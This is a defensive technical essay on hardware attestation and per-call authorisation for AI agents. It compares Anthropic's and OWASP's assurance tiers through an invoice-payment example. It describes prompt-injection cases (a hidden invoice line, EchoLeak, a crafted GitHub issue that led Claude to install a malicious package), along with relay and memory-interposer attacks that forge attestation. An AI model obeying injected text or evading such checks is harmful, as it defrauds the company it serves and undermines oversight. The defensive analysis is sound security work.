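# Attested workload identity and risk-scored authorisation for AI agents at the highest assurance level

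## What the highest assurance tier asks for

Attested workload identity lets a running program prove what it is, using signed evidence from the hardware it runs on. Risk-scored authorisation is a way of deciding whether to allow each of that program's requests, with an estimate of the danger as one of the inputs. Both ideas originated outside artificial intelligence, but security engineers now want them for AI agents because companies have started to let agents send email, change databases and move money.

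An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and acts on its output by calling tools. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside system to read, write, send, pay or run something. The receiving system must establish who is making the request (authentication) and decide whether to allow it (authorisation).

Two documents from 2026 grade the controls for this by strictness. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the guide *Zero Trust for AI agents*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance, published version 1.0 of the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). "Zero trust" means that a system verifies the origin of every request and authorises each one separately, even when it comes from inside the company network.

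### Why an agent needs an identity of its own

Many agents run under an employee's login or share an API key (a long secret string) with other programs. If an agent uses an accounts clerk's login, the bank's records show the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent made a payment, and nobody can reduce the agent's rights without reducing the clerk's. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), an access-control vendor's reading of the guide, reports that Anthropic calls this an "attribution gap", in which it becomes impossible to limit each agent to what it needs.

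Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in current deployments. The user's software logs in with the company's identity provider, but downstream agents and tools rely on separate authentication systems, and nothing ties their requests to a program whose state has been checked.

The usual remedy treats the agent as a workload, a running piece of software, such as a process or container, that has its own identity. This workload identity is a name bound to a cryptographic key that the workload can prove it holds. The proof only authenticates the agent, so a bank can be quite sure that the invoice agent is calling and still have good reason to refuse the payment.

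### The payment

Suppose an agent reads suppliers' invoices from a company's email and pays them through a bank's interface. An email arrives from a supplier that the company has paid for years, with an invoice for £20,000 and a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent's model reads the email and produces a tool call to pay £20,000 to the new account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the email, but the tool call looks the same in both cases.

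At the highest tier, the call depends on the following parts, in this order:

1. The machine that runs the agent produces evidence: signed measurements of the software it has loaded. The signature comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and signs records of what a machine has loaded, or from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory is shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operator.
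2. A verifier, the service that judges evidence, compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements it expects, and reports the result. Steps 1 and 2 together are remote attestation.
3. An identity system issues the agent a short-lived credential. SPIFFE is an open standard for such systems, SPIRE is the software most often used to run it, and an SVID is the identity document that the agent receives.
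4. The agent sends the payment call with proof of possession, a signature showing that the sender holds the private key to which the credential is bound.
5. A policy enforcement point, the component that lets a request through or stops it, holds the call.
6. A scoring component produces a risk score, a number estimating how likely, how harmful, or both, an illegitimate call would be.
7. A policy decision point answers whether the rules allow the call. It can also demand a step-up: further proof, or a human's approval, before the call proceeds.
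8. The enforcement point acts on the answer, and the bank either receives the call or does not.

The first three steps happen before the email arrives and repeat whenever the credential needs renewing, and the other five happen on every call. The terms for the decision and enforcement points are older than AI agents. *Agentic AI Security Reference Architecture* (2026) traces them to a publication of the US standards institute NIST. That publication also defines policy information points, which supply facts such as a risk score for the decision, and a policy administration point, which manages the rules.

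### Stolen tokens and prompt injection

An agent might log in to the bank with a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. An attacker who copies the token out of a log file can then order payments from a laptop in another country, even if the agent has done nothing wrong and is not running. Short expiry times limit the damage. Proof of possession gives more protection by requiring the caller to prove it holds a key, without which a copied credential is useless.

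Prompt injection works differently. It is text in the material an agent reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions; Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes such attacks as attempts to trick models into costly actions they would otherwise not take. Say the invoice has a line of white type at the foot, telling the model that the finance department has already verified the new account. The model accepts this, and the agent signs the payment with its real key, on the attested machine, running the approved software. Steps 1 to 4 all succeed, and they ought to, because nothing about the agent's identity is false. (A cruder fraud needs no injection at all. The email can simply lie about the bank details, which works on human clerks too.)

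Both the pure and the mixed form have occurred in practice. Harrell (2026), who works in marketing for the security vendor Cequence, describes a pure case called EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in a shared document made a Microsoft 365 Copilot session leak data. The assistant already had permission to read the document. In the mixed form, the attacker uses an injection to get credentials. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a practitioner's review of a pre-release AISVS, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, by opening a GitHub issue with a crafted title. The title led the Claude model to install a malicious package, which poisoned a build cache and so let the attacker steal the credentials used to publish Cline's editor extension.

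OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, lists the two threats as separate risks, "Agent Goal Hijack", which covers injection, and "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (OWASP, 2025). LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* sets out controls against goal hijack that treat emails, documents and messages from other agents as untrusted input. The OWASP list, as quoted by the identity vendor Descope, recommends least privilege plus human approval for goal-changing actions to counter goal hijack. For identity abuse, it recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for each task.

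So far, models cannot dependably learn to ignore the white type. *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook*, a summary of Anthropic's guide by the security blog Black & White Path, cites Microsoft research finding that language models cannot reliably tell content from instructions. It also reports success rates of "up to 100%" for direct injection across model families, though that is a worst case and doesn't indicate the typical rate. Designers of steps 5 to 8 should still assume that a correctly identified agent will sometimes ask for the wrong thing.

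### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its guide on 27 May 2026, and sources differ on the names of its tiers. Anthropic's announcement page calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, and Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents* repeats those names. Pomerium, the compliance vendor Sprinto and the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* all report Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The guide itself almost certainly uses this second set, because Pomerium quotes a sentence from it that begins "Expect the Advanced tier to become Enterprise standard". The account below therefore uses the second set too. Because "Advanced" is the middle tier on the web page and the top tier in the guide, a buyer who asks a supplier for "Advanced" controls should specify which tier they mean.

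Here is what each tier asks for where identity and authorisation are concerned, as Pomerium and Black & White Path report it:

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique cryptographic identity per agent; short-lived tokens | X.509 certificates; mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are | Keys held in a TPM or a hardware security module; remote attestation |
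| Authorisation | Permissions by role, with refusal as the default | Permissions that depend on context: time, location, data sensitivity, risk score | A fresh decision at every action, drawing on threat intelligence and behaviour analysis |
| Duration of rights | Fixed minimal roles | Extra rights for a task, then back to the baseline | Rights that expire the moment the work is done |
| Isolation | By identity, with network barriers as a backstop | A sandbox per agent | Confidential computing, meaning work inside a TEE |

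Static API keys and shared service passwords do not meet even the Foundation tier, as the news site ForkLog also notes.

Risk scores seem to enter at the middle tier, Enterprise. Black & White Path lists them there as one attribute among several, and Dick Hardt, an identity specialist who reviewed the guide, describes the guide's context-based control as adding "time of day or a risk score". The top tier, Advanced, changes how often the system decides. An Enterprise deployment can consult a score when a session opens and then let the session run. Under Advanced, the invoice agent could open a session, pay forty routine invoices, and still face a new decision on the forty-first because the payee's account is new.

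Anthropic's best-known contribution is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* explains that rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message used to delay attacks because human attackers get bored or run out of money. An attacker using a model has far more patience, and ten thousand attempts cost little more than ten. Anthropic gives hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and network paths that do not exist as examples of controls that pass the test.

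Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, accepts the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious, and applies it to the guide's own baseline of short-lived bearer tokens. Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it until it expires, so cutting its life from a year to ten minutes makes theft more tedious but still possible. Hardt argues that this should count as a failure by Anthropic's standard. Only a private key that never leaves the agent's machine would pass, and the guide calls for one only at the top tier. Hardt has a stake in this argument because he goes on to recommend AAuth, a protocol built on signed requests. The argument still holds, but signed requests don't make attacks impossible either. An attacker who controls the agent's machine cannot take the key, but can keep requesting signatures until they are removed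 from the machine.

Hardt's second objection matters more for the £20,000. He argues that the guide's scheme gives an agent permission to use the payments tool, but treats the amount and payee as input to check for malformed values. He wants the permission itself to specify them, as in "at most $3,000, to this payee, once, before Friday". This would stop the invoice payment, because no grant would exist for the new account. It would also stop payment after a real change of bank by the supplier, until a person dealt with it.

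Another review, the newsletter essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, questions the test's premise because attackers pay for their model use like everyone else, so friction still costs them something. That is true, but when each attempt costs only a few dollars and £20,000 is at stake, the added expense does little to protect the invoice company.

The most serious complaint about the guide as a document, made in the same essay, is that it names no authors and cites no sources, which in the reviewer's view makes it a commercial. The reviewer also found errors. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to 2020, omitting John Kindervag, who coined and popularised the model at the research firm Forrester in 2010. It also claims that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, but no such single deadline exists. The hosts of the podcast Practical AI (2026) add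 that Anthropic, as a seller of agents, has "a horse in this race".

The lack of sources and named authors counts fairly little against the tiers where the guide recommends a mechanism. Mutual TLS and hardware keys have public specifications, so an engineer can judge them without knowing who recommended them. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* itself calls the tiered controls competent, and *Diving into an Agentic AI Taxonomy*, written by zero-trust practitioners, finds the guide a useful starting point. The lack matters more for the empirical claims, such as the claim that exploits now take hours and cost a few dollars, and for the sorting into tiers. The guide gives no source or named author for its decision to wait until the top tier to require a fresh decision at every action, so that choice rests on Anthropic's judgement alone. Anthropic can name an author when it chooses to, as it did for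 its July 2026 follow-up, *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), which is by its deputy security chief.

### OWASP's three levels

OWASP's standard is a checklist for auditors. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 testable requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. OWASP describes Level 1 as the baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP wants most production systems to reach at least that level. Level 3 is for systems that must withstand skilled attackers, and OWASP's examples are regulated industries, high-value targets, critical infrastructure and safety-critical AI.

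Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." In a pre-release draft, OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, C9.4.3 covered tamper-evident logs. Credential rotation was 9.4.4, a Level 3 requirement that also called for rapid revocation after a suspected compromise.

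The draft is still the clearest view of how OWASP ranked the controls that concern the invoice payment, so long as nobody takes its numbers or levels for those of 1.0:

| Draft number | Requirement, in short | Draft level |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4.1 | Each agent instance has its own cryptographic identity and does not reuse a user's credentials | 1 |
| 9.2.1 | The system blocks financial transfers and other irreversible actions until a human approves | 1 |
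| 9.2.3 | The approval is cryptographically bound to the exact parameters of the action | 2 |
| 9.6.3 | The system decides authorisation afresh on every call, using current context, including risk | 2 |
| 9.6.4 | Application logic or a policy engine makes access decisions, never the model | 2 |
| 9.6.6 | The policy decision point checks the agent's own permissions and the user's delegated ones separately, and refuses if either falls short | 2 |

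Attestation was covered in another chapter. OWASP's *付録 D*, the Japanese edition of a pre-release appendix, lists workload attestation for confidential computing as 4.5.3, TPM-based attestation as 4.7.1 and policy decision engines as 5.2.6, but doesn't give their levels. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary of the released text for the consultancy LRQA, confirms that the agent chapter still covers agent identity, runtime authorisation and human approval of high-impact actions. In September 2026, OWASP announced a separate Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems (OWASP, 2026).

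Anthropic's tiers and OWASP's draft both put a cryptographic identity for each agent at the lowest level, but they disagree about where a fresh, risk-informed decision on every call belongs. Anthropic puts it in the top tier, while OWASP's draft put it at the middle level. OWASP's placement looks better for agents that handle money. Attestation lets the bank identify the software that is calling, and a fraudulent invoice doesn't change that software. The per-call decision is the first automated point at which the new account could be detected.

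### Who needs the top tier

Most organisations do not need the highest assurance tier. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's Advanced tier is for regulated industries, national-security work and anyone for whom a breach would have severe consequences. For other organisations, Advanced is an aspiration and Enterprise is the sensible target. Foundation alone is enough only for small teams. OWASP intends its Level 3 for nearly the same group as Advanced.

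The guide's notion of blast radius, the total damage possible if an attacker takes control of an agent, is a better basis for choosing a tier than sector, which is only a rough indicator. Sprinto advises measuring it across everything an agent can reach by chaining its tools together, because several modest permissions can combine to give it extensive access. An agent that reads invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to release can do limited harm, so the middle tier is ample. If the same agent can release £20,000 at a time, unattended, from an account holding several million, it is a high-value target in any industry, and hardware-bound keys and attestation are worth pricing.

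Even there, human approval of the transfer is the control most relevant to today's email. OWASP's draft placed human approval at Level 1, and Pomerium reports that Anthropic calls it non-negotiable for consequential actions at any tier. A company should therefore have approval in place before it buys attestation.

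## How hardware proves what software is running

The identity system should not issue the invoice agent a credential until it has verified what software the agent's server is running. An attacker who controls the server can falsify anything its ordinary software reports. In remote attestation, a protected piece of hardware therefore reports what is running and signs the report with a key that the ordinary software cannot reach.

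*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary. Published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, it defines roles without fixing a format or a protocol. Besides the verifier, it names the *attester*, the machine that produces evidence, and the *relying party*, which acts on the verifier's judgement. For the invoice agent, the attester is the server and the relying party is normally the company's own identity system, so the bank sees only the resulting credential. A bank could also act as the relying party itself. One of the RFC's opening examples is a bank backend that deals with a system only after confirming that it is in a good state.

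The verifier also needs information from two other sources. An *endorser*, usually the chip's manufacturer, certifies that a signing key belongs to genuine hardware. A *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements. For the invoice agent's code, this provider has to be the company, since the chip maker doesn't know which code the company intends to run.

### One round of attestation

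1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The attester gathers its measurements. Each one is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or block of memory that comes out completely different if a single byte changes. The machine has usually taken them earlier, while starting up.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private attestation key that should never leave the chip.
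4. The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate chain behind it. It already holds the manufacturer's root certificate, and it follows the chain from there down to the chip's own key.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. The test may be exact equality, but it can also be a range (firmware no older than a given version) or membership of an approved set.
6. The verifier signs an attestation result, either a plain pass or fail or a longer list of facts. The relying party applies its own policy to that result, and until a good one arrives it treats the machine as non-compliant.

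The certificate check in step 4 depends on the security of the factory process that puts attestation keys into chips. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this process can forge evidence.

The nonce prevents replay, in which an attacker submits valid evidence recorded earlier. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client programs, requires that any evidence the verifier accepts was generated in response to the current request. The attester can instead show freshness with a signed timestamp, but that needs a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs have none inside the protected area. Alternatively, a central service can periodically send out a new identifier for all attesters to include in their evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each machine.

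### Passport and background check

The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the agent's server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back, and presents that result to relying parties as needed. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

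The passport suits a bank because the bank needs to trust only the verifier's signature and does not have to understand Intel's or AMD's evidence formats. The server can also show the same result to several banks. The drawback is that a passport issued at nine o'clock does not reflect a change made at ten. If the verifier goes down, servers cannot get new passports, but they can keep using the ones they hold until those expire.

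A background check gives the relying party a new judgement each time it asks, but the verifier must be working each time. The evidence also passes through the relying party, and it can list firmware versions, which would help an attacker identify vulnerable machines. This exposure hardly matters inside one company, so the identity system can run the background check on the agent's server and then issue a short-lived credential, which the bank accepts much as it would a passport. The RFC allows such combinations.

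### How a TPM adds up a boot

A TPM relies on a chain of other components to send it measurements. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system) before running it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before running that, and the kernel can measure the agent's program. Because each stage measures the next before running it, a doctored bootloader can't falsify its own measurement.

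The TPM keeps the running total in a platform configuration register, or PCR. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only *extend* it:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed value when the machine powers up, and after each extension its value depends on the new measurement and all the earlier ones.

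A toy version of H, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits.

| Component loaded | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (power on) | | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 087 | 859 |
| Kernel | 530 | 159 |
| Agent program | 266 | 195 |

If the kernel and the bootloader swap places, the register ends at 185 even though the machine has loaded the same four things. The order matters because malware that runs first and then loads all the approved software would otherwise look clean. The formula includes the malware's measurement before the others, which changes every value that follows.

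In the toy example, an attacker could start from any wrong total and work out a number that brings the register back to 195. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### One changed file

On Monday the verifier sends the nonce 5521. The server returns the register value 195 and the nonce, both signed by the TPM, along with a log of the four measurements. The verifier recalculates the register value from the log and gets 195, which matches the signed value. All four measurements are on its reference list, so it issues a positive result.

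Overnight, somebody edits the file in the agent's program that holds the address of the bank's interface, and restarts the server. The program's measurement is now 711. On Tuesday the verifier sends 8094, and the signed register comes back as 640. The log shows 711, which is not on the reference list, so the verifier refuses.

If the attacker alters the log to show 266 again, the log adds up to 195 but the signed register holds 640, so the verifier rejects the evidence. Resending Monday's evidence also fails, because it contains Monday's nonce.

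An honest engineer who updates the file but forgets to add the new measurement to the reference values gets the same refusal, so someone has to keep those values current. The register also covers only what somebody chose to measure, which does not include the text of an invoice.

### What a TEE adds

A TPM doesn't hide the machine's memory from whoever runs it. If the agent runs on a rented server, an administrator at the cloud company could read the agent's private key from memory without changing the TPM's register.

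A TEE is meant to close that gap. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the current designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). In a confidential virtual machine, as this is called, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the host software that runs all the virtual machines on the server.

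The processor measures the virtual machine's contents at launch and signs that measurement, along with details of its own firmware, using a key derived from a secret inside the chip. TDX also provides runtime registers that software in the virtual machine can extend as it would a TPM's. The verifier no longer needs reference values for the host's operating system, because the design treats the host as untrusted.

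The processor's evidence doesn't cover a graphics processor (GPU). If the agent sends its prompts to a model company over the internet, this makes no difference on the agent's side, because the GPU is in someone else's building and any evidence about it has to come from there. If the company using the agent runs the model locally, invoices and payment instructions pass through the GPU, so the verifier needs evidence about both chips.

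Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. Their example is a large router in which every slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects it all and sends it to the verifier. With a local model, the confidential virtual machine has the main slot's role. It requests signed evidence from the GPU, sends it to the verifier with its own, and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU's manufacturer provides a separate certificate chain for the GPU's evidence.

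The weak point is the link between the processor's evidence and the GPU's, because software in the virtual machine makes that link and only the processor's evidence covers that software. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can present an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and run the GPU work with no protection.

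### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes a file at the moment the machine loaded it. Suppose the agent's PDF reader has a bug, and a malicious invoice exploits it to run the attacker's code inside the agent's process. The file on disk hasn't changed and nothing has extended the register. If the verifier sends a new nonce, the TPM signs the old measurement again, and the server still passes attestation.

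According to the RFC, a nonce shows when the hardware signed the evidence but not how long before that the machine took the measurements, and the machine's state can change right after signing. So attesting every five minutes instead of every day catches a server that has restarted with different software, but it catches the PDF exploit only if something also measures the running process again.

A hostile host can sometimes tamper with a confidential virtual machine, even though TEEs are meant to prevent this. Researchers published several such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026, and the ones described below need no special equipment.

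StackWarp, disclosed in January, lets a malicious host redirect a program inside the protected machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls for an internal setting, and AMD has released mitigations. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and write inside a fully attested virtual machine.

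Two further attacks let a malicious host forge attestation reports. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, interferes with how the chip routes memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers claim a 100% success rate and that firmware fixes exist. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another attack on the same routing system, and forged reports are one of its results.

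These attacks undermine AMD's claims more than the physical attacks do, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a hostile hypervisor. But manufacturers can patch many flaws of this kind. The evidence includes the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse machines without the patch, provided somebody updates the rule.

### Evidence from another machine

A nonce shows that a genuine machine has just answered, but that machine may not be the one requesting the credential. In a relay attack, the attacker runs a modified agent on their own computer, receives the verifier's challenge, and passes it to a server that runs the approved software. That server signs the response, and the attacker sends the verifier evidence that is both genuine and fresh.

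The standard defence against relayed evidence is to bind the evidence to a key. The attester creates a key pair inside its protected environment and includes a hash of the public key in what the hardware signs. The relying party then accepts a connection only if the other party proves it holds the matching private key, which an attacker relaying the evidence does not have.

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual encrypted web connection. The researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay. The flaw received a high severity rating and affected products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

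Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose a tighter binding. Their system attests that the one-time key material for a particular connection came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. They report that it adds little overhead and requires no changes to applications. In this and most other work on attested TLS, a client checks a server, but when an identity system checks the invoice agent, a server is checking a client. *PRA-TLS* addresses that case, where the client program may be malicious and may do the relaying itself.

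Another approach checks where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines evidence from the TEE and from a TPM in the cloud provider's host, and compares their registers. If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a real data centre, the registers normally won't match. To pass the check, the attacker would have to reproduce matching values on both platforms.

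### Physical attacks on memory

Everything so far assumes that the attestation key stays inside the chip. In 2025, academics showed that people with cheap equipment and physical access to the server could break that assumption. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or disturb traffic between the processor and memory.

That traffic is encrypted, but current server chips encrypt it deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. An observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger scheme to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

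| Attack | Result | Equipment cost | Access needed | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Extracts the key that signs Intel SGX evidence | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Reads and changes memory under Intel SGX; also affects AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Physical access and privileged control of the software | Intel: out of scope, though an integrity mode on newer chips can help. AMD: no mitigations |
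| TEE.fail (2025) | Extracts an Intel key and forges SGX and TDX evidence; takes signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no mitigations |
| DDRop (2026) | Takes full control of an Intel TDX virtual machine and forges its evidence; weaker effect on AMD | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the software | Both: outside the threat model |

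SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. The WireTap cost comes from SecurityWeek. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, verifiers could not distinguish WireTap's forged evidence from genuine evidence. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM costs $50 and bypasses checks that Intel and AMD run when a machine starts.

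TEE.fail showed that the problem extends to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail setup from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier relays an account that the attack takes three minutes.

TEE.fail had different results on Intel and AMD, although news reports tend to say it broke both alike. On Intel, the researchers obtained a key that lets them forge attestation. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. The AMD result is narrower, but it would still be serious for the invoice agent, whose private key could be held in such a library.

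*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed that September with an interposer that drops some writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data. The encryption keeps data secret but does not check that it is current. The board runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the machine down. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch is not feasible.

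The manufacturers have not changed their position. Intel points to its 2021 paper, which said that this encryption offers limited protection against someone with physical access, and it declined to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the point for newer chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does the same for Battering RAM's technique.

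Intel and AMD are right that they never promised this protection. But many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the people who run the server, and those people can open the server's case. TEE.fail found this mismatch to be worst in blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a machine at home as long as its attestation passes.

### What one stolen key does

Each Intel server has a provisioning key with a certificate from Intel. That key certifies the machine's attestation keys, which sign the evidence. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key from a machine that had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, then used it to certify attestation keys they had made. With those keys, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any processor.

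A verifier that accepts any genuine, updated Intel chip will accept those reports, so the damage reaches every relying party with that rule, including companies with no connection to the compromised machine. Each relying party loses whatever it gives the impostor, though the stolen key does not open the memory of honest servers. The invoice company, for example, could give a valid credential in the agent's name to a computer in somebody's flat, and the proof of possession on every later call would be correct.

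An attack on one machine does more damage when many machines share the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, kept a single master key on every machine that validated its transactions. The researchers attacked one machine's memory and used what they found to obtain the key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

Recovery is difficult. A manufacturer can revoke a compromised chip's certificate only once it knows which chip to revoke, and KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that the attack leaves no trace. Intel has a procedure for restoring trust after a compromise, which *SGX.fail* describes as unique among TEEs at the time, but it relies partly on processor microcode updates. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption on current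 chips. An attacker could therefore extract a new key from an updated machine in the same way.

The better defence is to accept only chips the company owns, rather than every chip the manufacturer has certified. Birkholz and colleagues already warned that a manufacturer's endorsement may not be enough to authorise a machine, and that a company may want this restriction. With a tool Sakurai has built, the company signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one of those certificates. A stolen key remains tied to the chip it came from, so evidence forged with it shows the wrong identifier and fails. The check adds a few milliseconds.

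Intel and AMD each offer a version of this idea. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them, and Intel lets a machine's owner sign an endorsement of it. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, objects that each covers only one manufacturer's chips. The objection is fair for a company that uses chips from more than one manufacturer, but it matters little to one that runs the invoice agent on a single type of server.

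The verifier also has to bind the evidence to the connection, because identifying the chip doesn't by itself stop every relay. If a doctored agent forwards the challenge to one of the company's own unmodified servers, the evidence that comes back carries an approved chip identifier.

### If the company trusts the data centre

Interposers are much less of a worry if the company owns its servers, or rents them from a cloud provider whose staff and buildings it trusts. Some risk remains. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware, and someone might tamper with a server before delivery. Sakurai leaves both cases to the organisation's own physical security.

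Trusting one data centre does not stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its key elsewhere, and using that key to send forged evidence to the company's verifier. That threat remains until the verifier accepts only listed chips. Relay attacks also remain possible, because they need no physical access to the honest server.

Some attacks by the host remain possible. An honest cloud provider won't attack its customer's virtual machine, but an intruder who takes over its hypervisor might, so firmware patches still matter. Such an intruder could also infer secrets by watching which parts of memory a protected program uses. AMD's *TDXRay* comments on a study that did this to Intel's TDX. AMD regards such techniques as known and outside its threat model for SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write cryptographic code whose timing doesn't depend on secret values.

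A company that trusts the operator also has less reason to buy a TEE. On the company's own physically secured servers, a TPM already detects the changed file, and the TEE mainly protects against someone who breaks into the host software. TPMs have flaws too. Sakurai points to TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM attestation that needs no physical access.

None of these arrangements stops an exploit in the running agent. An agent with a bug in its PDF reader still passes the checks, because the reader is on the reference list, the chip is on the company's list, and the signature is valid.

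## What can and cannot be measured in an AI agent

The checks described so far cover the server and the files it loads, but not instructions it fetches from a database after it starts. Suppose the invoice agent's instructions are fetched this way and include a sentence forbidding payment to a changed account until somebody has phoned the supplier. Somebody could delete that sentence, and the signed measurements would all still match.

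*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and returns the outcomes to the model. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. The harness can be measured in the ordinary way because it is code. The model and the scaffold are harder to measure, and they influence what the agent does just as much.

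The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* describes its Risk Map as a common taxonomy of AI risks across the whole life of a system. The coalition's repository has a control named Agent Integrity Management. To apply such a control, a company needs a list of the parts to check.

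### An inventory of the invoice agent

The intervals in this table are rough and will vary from company to company.

| Part | Can the company hash it? | Who can vouch for it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host firmware and operating system | Yes, at startup | The manufacturer for the chip; the company or its cloud provider for the software | Every few weeks or months, with patches |
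| Container image (the packaged files that the agent runs from) | Yes | The team that built it | Every release |
| Agent code | Yes, usually as part of the image | The company, or the supplier of the agent framework | Every release |
| Model weights on the company's own machines | Yes | The model's developer | When the company replaces the model |
| Hosted model | No | Only the provider | When the provider decides |
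| System prompt | Yes | The company | Every few days or weeks |
| Tool definitions | Yes | Whoever runs the tool | Whenever the tool's operator edits them |
| Configuration | Yes | The company | Every few days or weeks |
| Memory | Yes, but there is no fixed value to compare it with | Nobody, for the truth of its contents | Every run |

The parts lower down the table tend to change faster. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly treats a model's identity as stable until somebody retrains it, while an agent's configuration may last for only one session or task. A machine's startup measurements usually miss these fast-changing parts.

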